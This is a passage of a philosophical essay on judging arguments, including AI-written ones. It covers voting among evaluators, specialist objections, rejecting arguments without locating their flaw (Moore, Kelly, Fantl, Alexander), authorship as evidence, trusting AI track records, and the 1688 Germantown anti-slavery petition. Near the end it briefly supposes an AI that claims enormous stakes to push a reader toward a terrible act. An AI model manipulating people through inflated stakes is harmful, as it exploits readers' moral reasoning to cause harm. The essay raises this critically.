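When several people evaluate an argument, each can write down a verdict, a confidence level and the weakest step before hearing from the others. They then exchange notes, and anyone who changes their verdict has to say why. This helps keep an objection that only one person raised from being lost, because it is already on paper when the others start to disagree. The debate experiments suggest that this is worth doing, since outnumbered AI judges often gave way, and discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. But writing separately can't make people's judgments more independent than they already were.

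The effect on good arguments depends on how many evaluators must approve. Suppose three lenient evaluators make independent errors. If two approvals are enough, they credit about 45 of the 50 good arguments, more than a single evaluator would, and 99 of the 950 flawed ones, so 31% of the credited arguments hold up. Requiring all three approvals raises that share to 77%, because only 8 flawed arguments are credited, but it also cuts the number of good arguments credited to 26, so nearly half are missed.

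Philosophers would do better to investigate every specific objection in the notes first and use votes only for whatever remains in dispute. If two people approve the tempting reply to the Aunt Dahlia argument and the third explains the difference between holding a belief and reporting one, the explanation should outweigh the two approvals.

### Objections from specialists

A specialist may recognise an old argument, know the standard reply, or notice that a technical term has changed meaning, as Tao did with Allan Brooks's theory. The evaluator should ask for an objection to a particular step, get the best available answer to it, and have a third person decide whether the answer works. Acceptance by a journal is weaker evidence of such scrutiny if the referees were experts on the general subject but not on the premise that fails.

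An unanswered objection is not always a good reason to reject an argument. One text in the dataset by Cooper and colleagues defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them express their views honestly without thinking strategically. According to one critique, voters still face strategic choices. For example, a voter who likes two candidates almost equally may support only one to stop the other from winning. Four experts rated this critique at least 0.96 out of 1 for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, because it leaves much of the case for approval voting intact. An editor who rejected every argument that faced a correct objection would reject this one too.

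An objection's relevance also depends on what the author claimed. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the objection that utilitarianism has difficulty with infinite amounts of happiness, which is solid but hardly matters if the author limited the theory to finite cases. Specialists may be especially likely to raise a favourite objection where it doesn't apply, so the evaluator should ask them to quote the sentence they are attacking.

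Specialists can also be poor judges of work that replaces their own methods. When Gottlob Frege published the beginnings of modern logic in 1879, the logicians John Venn and Ernst Schröder judged it inferior to George Boole's system. Yet the formal languages that computers now use to check proofs developed partly from Frege's work. Including a reader from a neighbouring field might reduce this problem, though that reader will miss more technical mistakes than a specialist would.

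### Waiting for critics

Waiting reduces false recognition only if people use the time to look for flaws. Suppose critics expose a fifth of the surviving flawed arguments each year and never wrongly reject a good one. Of the 230 arguments credited at first, 17% are sound. The sound share of those still credited rises to 25% after two years and 66% after ten. If nobody reads the arguments, it stays at 17%. Few people checked the faulty definition in Gödel's manuscript, so 43 years of waiting did less to expose the fault than a serious attempt to formalise it.

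Keeping a proof private until it has been checked may prevent a false announcement, but it also means that only a few people can look for mistakes. OpenAI released its written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026, and by October 6 Hansen's team had shown that the Lean version did not match it. By contrast, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has kept private a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

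Taking time to think an argument over alone probably does little by itself, since asking philosophers to reflect didn't make their verdicts on moral cases any more stable. Double-checking improved Emery Cooper's ratings, but she was rechecking specific judgments against a detailed scoring guide. A reader who sets an argument aside for a week should therefore return to it with a specific task, such as writing a parody or restating each step without its key word.

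Delaying acceptance of a good argument can have the same effect as rejecting it when a decision is urgent. An ethics committee that needs to decide on a patient's treatment this week can't use an argument that critics won't finish examining for two years.

### Three grades of approval

Some of these drawbacks arise because evaluators either approve an argument or reject it. They could instead grade it as worth studying, having survived expert objections, or fit to act on. These grades are a proposal for philosophy, but mathematicians already do something similar. According to unwire.hk, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, after Lean's community had certified the proof. For its million-dollar prize, the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Although the proof was already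 correct, the institute also wants people to have had time to study it.

An argument could be worth studying even if it probably fails. The argument about old promises is invalid, but a philosopher might still use it to ask how much a person's character can change before the change matters morally. The lenient evaluator's 17% may be good enough here, because a mistake wastes only some reading time.

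To earn the second grade, an argument should have survived objections to particular steps from people who know the subject, and its record should include those objections and the replies.

The standard for acting on an argument depends on the stakes. If acting on a flawed argument does nine times as much harm as acting on a good one does good, the argument needs at least a 90% chance of holding up. From a base rate of 5%, three independent approvals from lenient evaluators raise the chance to 77%, and a fourth raises it to 93%. But only 20 or 21 of the 50 good arguments would get all four approvals. A pass-or-fail rule would reject the other 29 or 30. With grades, many of those could still be marked "worth studying", and somebody might later improve them or answer the objections to them.

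Grades would help only if people didn't confuse them. An author has an incentive to describe "worth studying" as "approved by experts", and a busy reader may not ask which grade the experts gave. For about 38 of the OpenAI theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the main result, which shows how easily such confusion could arise without anyone lying. A useful grade would therefore include the exact claim that people checked, the version of the argument they read and the objections they considered.

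## When may one reject an argument without finding its flaw?

Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that nobody can cross a room. He reasoned that a walker must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, then half of that, and so on, and that nobody can finish an endless series of tasks. People rejected this conclusion for more than two thousand years before mathematicians showed exactly how infinitely many distances can add up to a finite one. Some philosophers still think the mathematics doesn't fully answer Zeno.

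People could reasonably reject Zeno's conclusion without knowing where he went wrong. It is less clear that a reader may do the same with an AI's argument about ethics or consciousness after every available check has failed to expose a flaw. Philosophers have offered several defences of rejecting arguments this way, but a stubborn person could use any of them to dismiss a good argument.

### Being surer of the conclusion than of the premises

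The best-known defence of rejecting an argument without finding its flaw comes from G. E. Moore. Bertrand Russell held that nobody knows for certain that the object in front of them is a pencil. Moore replied that Russell's view rested on four assumptions, and that he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than he was of any of the four. David Lewis later used the term "Moorean facts" for things that people know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against them.

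Thomas Kelly sympathises with Moore in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of a 2005 article. As he explains it, Moore's response assumes that if a careful reader finds no flaw in an argument, either the argument has none or the reader lacks the knowledge or skill to see it. When the conclusion is that nothing moves, the second explanation is far more likely. Kelly thinks this is an unusually modest kind of dogmatism, because it appeals to the reader's own limitations.

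For example, suppose an argument has ten premises, each independently 95% likely, and its conclusion is true only if all ten are. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. But the reader also has separate evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the conclusion is false than if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the conclusion is true falls to about 1.5%, yet each premise is still about 88% likely. The reader can therefore be almost certain that some premise is false without having much reason to suspect any particular one.

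A reader has less justification for rejecting a short argument without finding its flaw. With only two such premises, the same evidence would leave each about 53% likely, so a reader who rejects the conclusion ought to have serious doubts about both.

The result also depends on how good the separate evidence is. If that evidence is only twice as likely to turn up when the conclusion is false as when it is true, the ten-premise argument still has a 43% chance of being right. Feeling very sure justifies the higher figure only if the reader would be unlikely to feel that sure when wrong.

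Kelly also argues against the rule that people should keep whichever belief they were surer of before they met the argument. Confidence often rests on the assumption that nobody has a good case for the other side, and a formidable argument undermines that assumption. As a child, Kelly was extremely confident that the Earth stood still, and probably less confident of some of the things people told him to the contrary, but it was still reasonable for him to change his mind. Waiting to see which belief feels stronger after hearing the argument doesn't help, because that is what the reader is trying to decide.

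Kelly concludes that people should keep whichever belief is more reasonable given all their evidence and arguments, a rule he admits is nearly trivial. He explains why this rule would still favour Moore by contrasting two philosophical methods. Some philosophers start from a general principle about knowledge and reject any ordinary claim that conflicts with it. Others start from clear cases, such as knowing one's own name, and use them to test the principle. Kelly thinks that sceptics depend on the first method, and that it looks much less attractive once stated openly.

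*Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* offers a strong reply. Nearly everyone agrees that science can overturn common sense, as when physicists showed that observers in relative motion can disagree about which events happen at the same time. But scientific arguments rely on philosophical assumptions, for example about when a simpler theory is more likely to be true. If those assumptions can be secure enough to help defeat common sense in physics, equally secure ones could do so in a purely philosophical argument. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails.

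Even if Kelly is right about pencils, few beliefs in ethics are as secure as the belief that pencils exist. Unlike that belief, philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases change with the order in which they read the cases.

### When the reader is a novice

Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He thinks that people can hold firm on some controversial subjects too, such as vaccines, the Kennedy assassination and the existence of God. His argument runs roughly:

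1. A person can know that a conclusion is false without being able to say what is wrong with an argument for it.
2. Such a person also knows that the argument is misleading.
3. People shouldn't let arguments that they know to be misleading change their minds.
4. So the person should not become any less confident.

Fantl supports step 1 partly with what he calls the Novice Knowledge Principle. *Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne 2024) explains the principle with an article by scientists paid by the tobacco industry, who claim that nobody has shown that smoking causes cancer. A reader with no training in statistics should expect to find the article convincing whether or not it is any good, so being convinced is very weak evidence that it is good.

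Suppose a technical argument has a 5% chance of being flawless, and nobody imagines a flaw in a flawless one. A novice overlooks the flaw in 95% of flawed arguments, and an expert in 20%. If the novice finds no flaw, the chance that the argument is flawless rises only from 5% to 5.2%. If the expert finds none, it rises to 21%. Everyone is a novice in most fields, so this matters more now that a chatbot can write a technical argument in any of them.

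Ballantyne agrees that the reader can dismiss the tobacco article, but his reason is that the reader knows that experts agree about smoking and that the authors have a motive to mislead. Fantl thinks an amateur can sometimes do without such evidence, because a claim may be obviously false. Ballantyne replies that a sense of the obvious is reliable only if experience has trained it, and an amateur lacks that experience in a specialised subject. He also imagines an amateur who reflects that an expert in the same position would have to become less confident. It seems odd that not having done the work should let the amateur stay confident.

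Fantl answers that the amateur may equally well expect an expert to find the flaw. He accepts that this changes if the amateur learns that an expert has looked and found nothing. A reader who can't find a flaw in an AI's argument should therefore ask somebody better qualified before drawing any conclusion from that failure. Asking an expert helps less in philosophy than in medicine, because philosophers often disagree.

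Step 3 causes a more general problem. Anyone who knows something could reason that all evidence against it must be misleading, and then ignore that evidence in advance. Saul Kripke noticed this puzzle, and Gilbert Harman replied in print in 1973 that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that justified ignoring it. *Knowledge And Dogmatism* (2013) argues that knowing something never entitles a person to ignore evidence against it. Fantl accepts a limited version of the dogmatic conclusion, but grants that people will misapply it when they only think they know. He compares it to the rule that a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, which is true but dangerous when the cook is wrong about the ingredients.

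### Refusing to be argued into things

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, gives a more practical version. A friend in business complained that he couldn't find staff with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting a conclusion when someone proves it to them. Alexander thinks most people are wise to lack this skill.

Alexander's main example is Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in a way that professional historians reject. Alexander found Velikovsky's books convincing, then the critics, then the replies to the critics. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and whose theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he would find false arguments in this subject as convincing as true ones, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence either way. He therefore thought it sensible to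 ignore the arguments and keep his original opinion.

This policy is more radical than Moore's, since it doesn't require the reader to be sure of anything. It suits someone who can ask a chatbot for a brilliant case for any position. However, the reader has to start with a reasonably good opinion. In ancient history, an outsider can adopt the specialists' view, but on a contested moral question, their starting opinion may come from nothing better than when and where they grew up.

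Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. The limit matters because someone who applied the policy everywhere could never learn from an argument. He also suspects that taking ideas seriously is safe mainly for people who are good at it. Readers then have to judge their own ability, and some of those who most need the policy will think they can do without it.

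### Is authorship evidence?

Readers also have to decide which arguments to read at all. In a piece published in July 2026, Schwitzgebel argued that readers should treat expert authorship as a sign of quality, even when an AI's text has exactly the same words. In passages quoted by Daily Nous, he adds that experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not know they have. An expert who merely approves an AI's draft can therefore lose what those sensitivities would have contributed and not notice.

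*Publishing Robots*, a draft paper by Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, argues that journals should judge papers by their excellence and not by who wrote them. They imagine Bob, who wakes to find that he has written an excellent philosophy paper in his sleep. The referees accept it before they read his cover letter explaining how he wrote it. They expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish the paper, and they say the same of one that appears when Bob's laptop falls down a flight of stairs. If how a paper came about doesn't matter in these cases, it shouldn't matter when an AI wrote it.

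The example stipulates that Bob's paper is excellent, but real referees have to judge a paper's quality themselves, and they make mistakes. In the invented figures used earlier, 5% of AI-written papers and 30% of human ones hold up. If a lenient evaluator approves a paper, the chance that it holds up rises to 17% for an AI-written paper and 63% for a human one. An argument's source therefore affects how far to trust a fallible reader's approval, even though it doesn't affect whether the argument holds up.

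The more of an argument readers check for themselves, the less its source matters. In the Daily Nous discussion, Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or a convincing account of consciousness, would not be worth reading if it came from an AI. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude arrived that November, and once the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it, readers didn't need to consider its authorship to judge whether it was correct. No checker can certify a theory of consciousness, so Schwitzgebel's argument has more force there.

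His argument also depends on experts being better philosophers than AI systems. If AI-written papers held up more often than human ones, the same reasoning would favour the AI-written papers. Either way, readers have to know whether a human or an AI wrote a paper. Eli Alshanetsky points out in the same discussion that journals have no public way to verify human authorship, so a rule requiring it would depend on authors' honesty and editors' guesses.

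Eva and colleagues accept that AI could overwhelm journals. They propose that at least one human sponsor each AI-written paper, checking its citations and vouching for its quality, and that journals limit the number of such papers. This would restore some of the evidence Schwitzgebel wants. But a sponsor approves finished text, which Schwitzgebel thinks takes much less thought than writing it.

Dan Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, objects to treating authorship only as evidence. He compares philosophy to literature, where an author's voice and history are part of the work's value. This is a reason to want people to keep writing philosophy, but not a reason to think that a particular argument from an AI fails.

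### Trusting a good record

An AI could also earn trust through its record on questions that people can check. The essay *Can AI do philosophy?* by Bentham's Bulldog, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, sets out a plan it credits to Carl Shulman:

1. Train several very capable AI systems to reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simplicity.
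2. Test them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Find out which ways of reasoning do best.
4. Ask the systems that use them the questions that nobody can check.

The best argument for the plan is that people already know many things they can't directly verify, such as that distant stars go on existing after they pass out of sight forever, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago complete with false memories. Evolution didn't select for being right about such things. It produced a general ability to reason, which people then applied to other questions. Training an AI on checkable problems might produce a similar ability, and developers could also aim directly at good philosophical reasoning, which evolution didn't do.

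Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. In one of several other routes the essay considers, philosophers assess AI systems slightly better than themselves, and those systems assess the next ones. If systems built in different ways agreed, that would be further evidence that they were right.

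Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early proposal for digital money, has long doubted that competence in philosophy will follow from competence in other areas. He has compared philosophy to hands in AI-generated pictures. For a time, image generators could produce convincing faces and landscapes but drew hands with six fingers. Anyone could notice that mistake by counting the fingers, but a subtle error in moral philosophy might never be so obvious.

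He also worries about partial improvement. Almost nobody trusted AI systems with philosophy while they were plainly bad at it. If they come to seem much better at it than they are, many more people will trust them and could be hard to dissuade. A good record in mathematics could make this worse by giving people a respectable reason to trust the systems.

Two systems could also have identical, superb records in mathematics and forecasting and still disagree about ethics. Suppose one treats firm judgments about particular cases as evidence and the other always follows the simplest principle. Given the hundred-step argument from torture to mild headaches, the first might reject the conclusion and the second accept it. We couldn't tell from their records which is right. Bentham's Bulldog concedes much of this point, since good reasoning from bad starting intuitions might only produce consistent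 mistakes. If the systems had learned those intuitions from the same human writing, their agreement would not remove the doubt.

The evidence so far is mixed. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, newer and larger models were generally better at ranking philosophical critiques, which suggests that some ability carries over, but extended reasoning added little.

Questions that used to belong to philosophy might provide a better test. A commenter on Kaufman's post points out that philosophers once debated whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning. People made progress on such questions and then stopped calling them philosophy, which makes the subject's record look worse than it is. Researchers could ask which ways of reasoning would have favoured the right answers before there was decisive evidence, although current models have already read those answers.

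### A petition that nobody answered

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a written protest against slavery. Its central argument was roughly:

1. People should treat others as they would want others to treat them, whatever the others' descent or colour.
2. Nobody would want to be seized, carried off and sold.
3. So nobody should do this to other people, or buy those to whom someone else has done it.

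The settlers asked anyone who disagreed to explain what gave Christians the right to keep slaves. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it on. The yearly meeting, which had authority over the whole region, declined to rule because the question affected so many other places. Neither meeting is known to have identified a flaw in the settlers' argument. The yearly meeting barred its members from owning slaves 88 years later, in 1776.

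Step 1 has exceptions, since a judge may send a thief to prison even though she wouldn't want to go there herself. But an exception needs a justification, such as a crime, and the enslaved people had committed no crime. The argument holds up once step 1 is amended to allow only justified exceptions.

Any of the policies above could have helped a Quaker dismiss the argument. A follower of Moore might have been more confident that respectable neighbours were not committing a great wrong than that step 1 applied to everyone. Someone as cautious as Alexander might have kept the colony's ordinary opinion. A reader who judged by authorship would have seen a few immigrants writing in imperfect English. A thinker's record on checkable questions would not have been a reliable guide either, since Aristotle, whose work in logic and zoology was among the best of the ancient world, argued that some people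 are slaves by nature.

Defenders of these policies can partly answer these objections. Fantl's novice principle covers only unfamiliar methods, so it doesn't apply here, since Quakers needed no special training to apply the golden rule. His main argument also requires knowledge, and nobody can know that slavery is permissible, because it isn't. But a slaveholder who wrongly thought he knew this would have felt just as entitled to ignore the petition.

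The probability example gives a better answer. People who profit from a practice and grow up among others who accept it will probably feel sure that it is permissible whether it is or not, so their certainty is weak evidence, perhaps closer to the figure of 2 than to 100. But if movement were an illusion, it would be very surprising for everyone to find it so useful to plan around. Moore's response is safest when people have had many chances to notice if a belief were wrong, and when nobody has much to gain from it.

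Still, people needn't accept every moral argument they can't refute. A Greek who thought slavery was cruel but couldn't answer Aristotle's defense of it would have been right to keep thinking so. Refusing to follow an argument can protect good convictions as well as bad ones. A reader today who feels certain that an AI's moral conclusion is monstrous may be in the position of that Greek or of the Pennsylvanian slaveholder, and can't tell which from the strength of the feeling.

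### Believing, investigating and acting

The Quakers had options besides accepting the petition or setting it aside. Belief, investigation and action call for different standards, and much of the dispute about dogmatism comes from applying one standard to all three.

A reader may disbelieve a conclusion without finding the flaw in the argument for it if the independent evidence against it is strong enough. The argument should usually still make the reader slightly less confident that the conclusion is false. In the ten-premise example, the reader ends up nearly certain that it is false, but not quite as certain as the separate evidence alone would justify. Fantl disagrees. He thinks a person who knows the conclusion is false should not lower their confidence at all. The drop in confidence is tiny for one argument about pencils, but it could become large if many independent arguments supported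 the same conclusion.

Rejecting a conclusion doesn't settle whether to keep examining the argument. Ballantyne suggests that being open-minded may just mean being willing to keep thinking. Fantl replies that a scholar could study Zeno for a lifetime while being wholly unwilling to believe him, and that this would not be open-mindedness. Whether it counts as open-mindedness may not matter much for finding errors, since a scholar who is sure that Zeno was wrong can still discover why, and might learn something about infinity.

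Engaging with opponents also has drawbacks. The Conversation's *People often extol the virtue of open-mindedness* is by a writer who spent several decades campaigning for same-sex marriage and debating its opponents on campuses. He is well aware of the drawbacks of such debates but thinks they are worth having on balance. Fantl thinks people should rarely take up arguments they know to be misleading if they don't intend to be moved by them. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that this kind of engagement can be fruitful.

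Nobody can investigate everything an AI writes, so Schwitzgebel's evidence about authorship is most useful for deciding what to read first. It is a poor reason to reject an argument that somebody has already examined closely, because the examination provides better evidence. An argument that affects people who have little power to object should also be read sooner than its author's reputation alone would justify, because its readers may be comfortable with being wrong.

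Whether one should act on an argument depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the argument is to be right. Suppose that keeping slaves, if it was wrong, did 20 times as much harm as freeing them would do if keeping them was permissible. A Quaker who disbelieved the petition's argument, but gave it a 5% chance of being right, would still have been obliged to free his slaves.

A writer can exploit this by claiming enormous stakes. If an AI argues that a trillion future minds will suffer unless its reader does something terrible today, a reader who multiplies the probability of that harm by its claimed size would find almost any such argument decisive, however unlikely. The Germantown petition didn't rely on its own claim about the stakes, because its readers already knew that slavery was dreadful for the enslaved. Evidence for the stakes should come from outside the argument wherever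 possible.

In some cases, such as whether an AI system can suffer, the only evidence for the stakes is still more philosophy. A Moorean would rely on firm judgments about familiar cases, but people have few firm judgments about artificial minds. Under Alexander's policy, readers would keep their initial opinion, although nobody has had much chance to test that opinion. Shulman would ask the system with the best record, but Wei Dai would doubt that its record covers the question.
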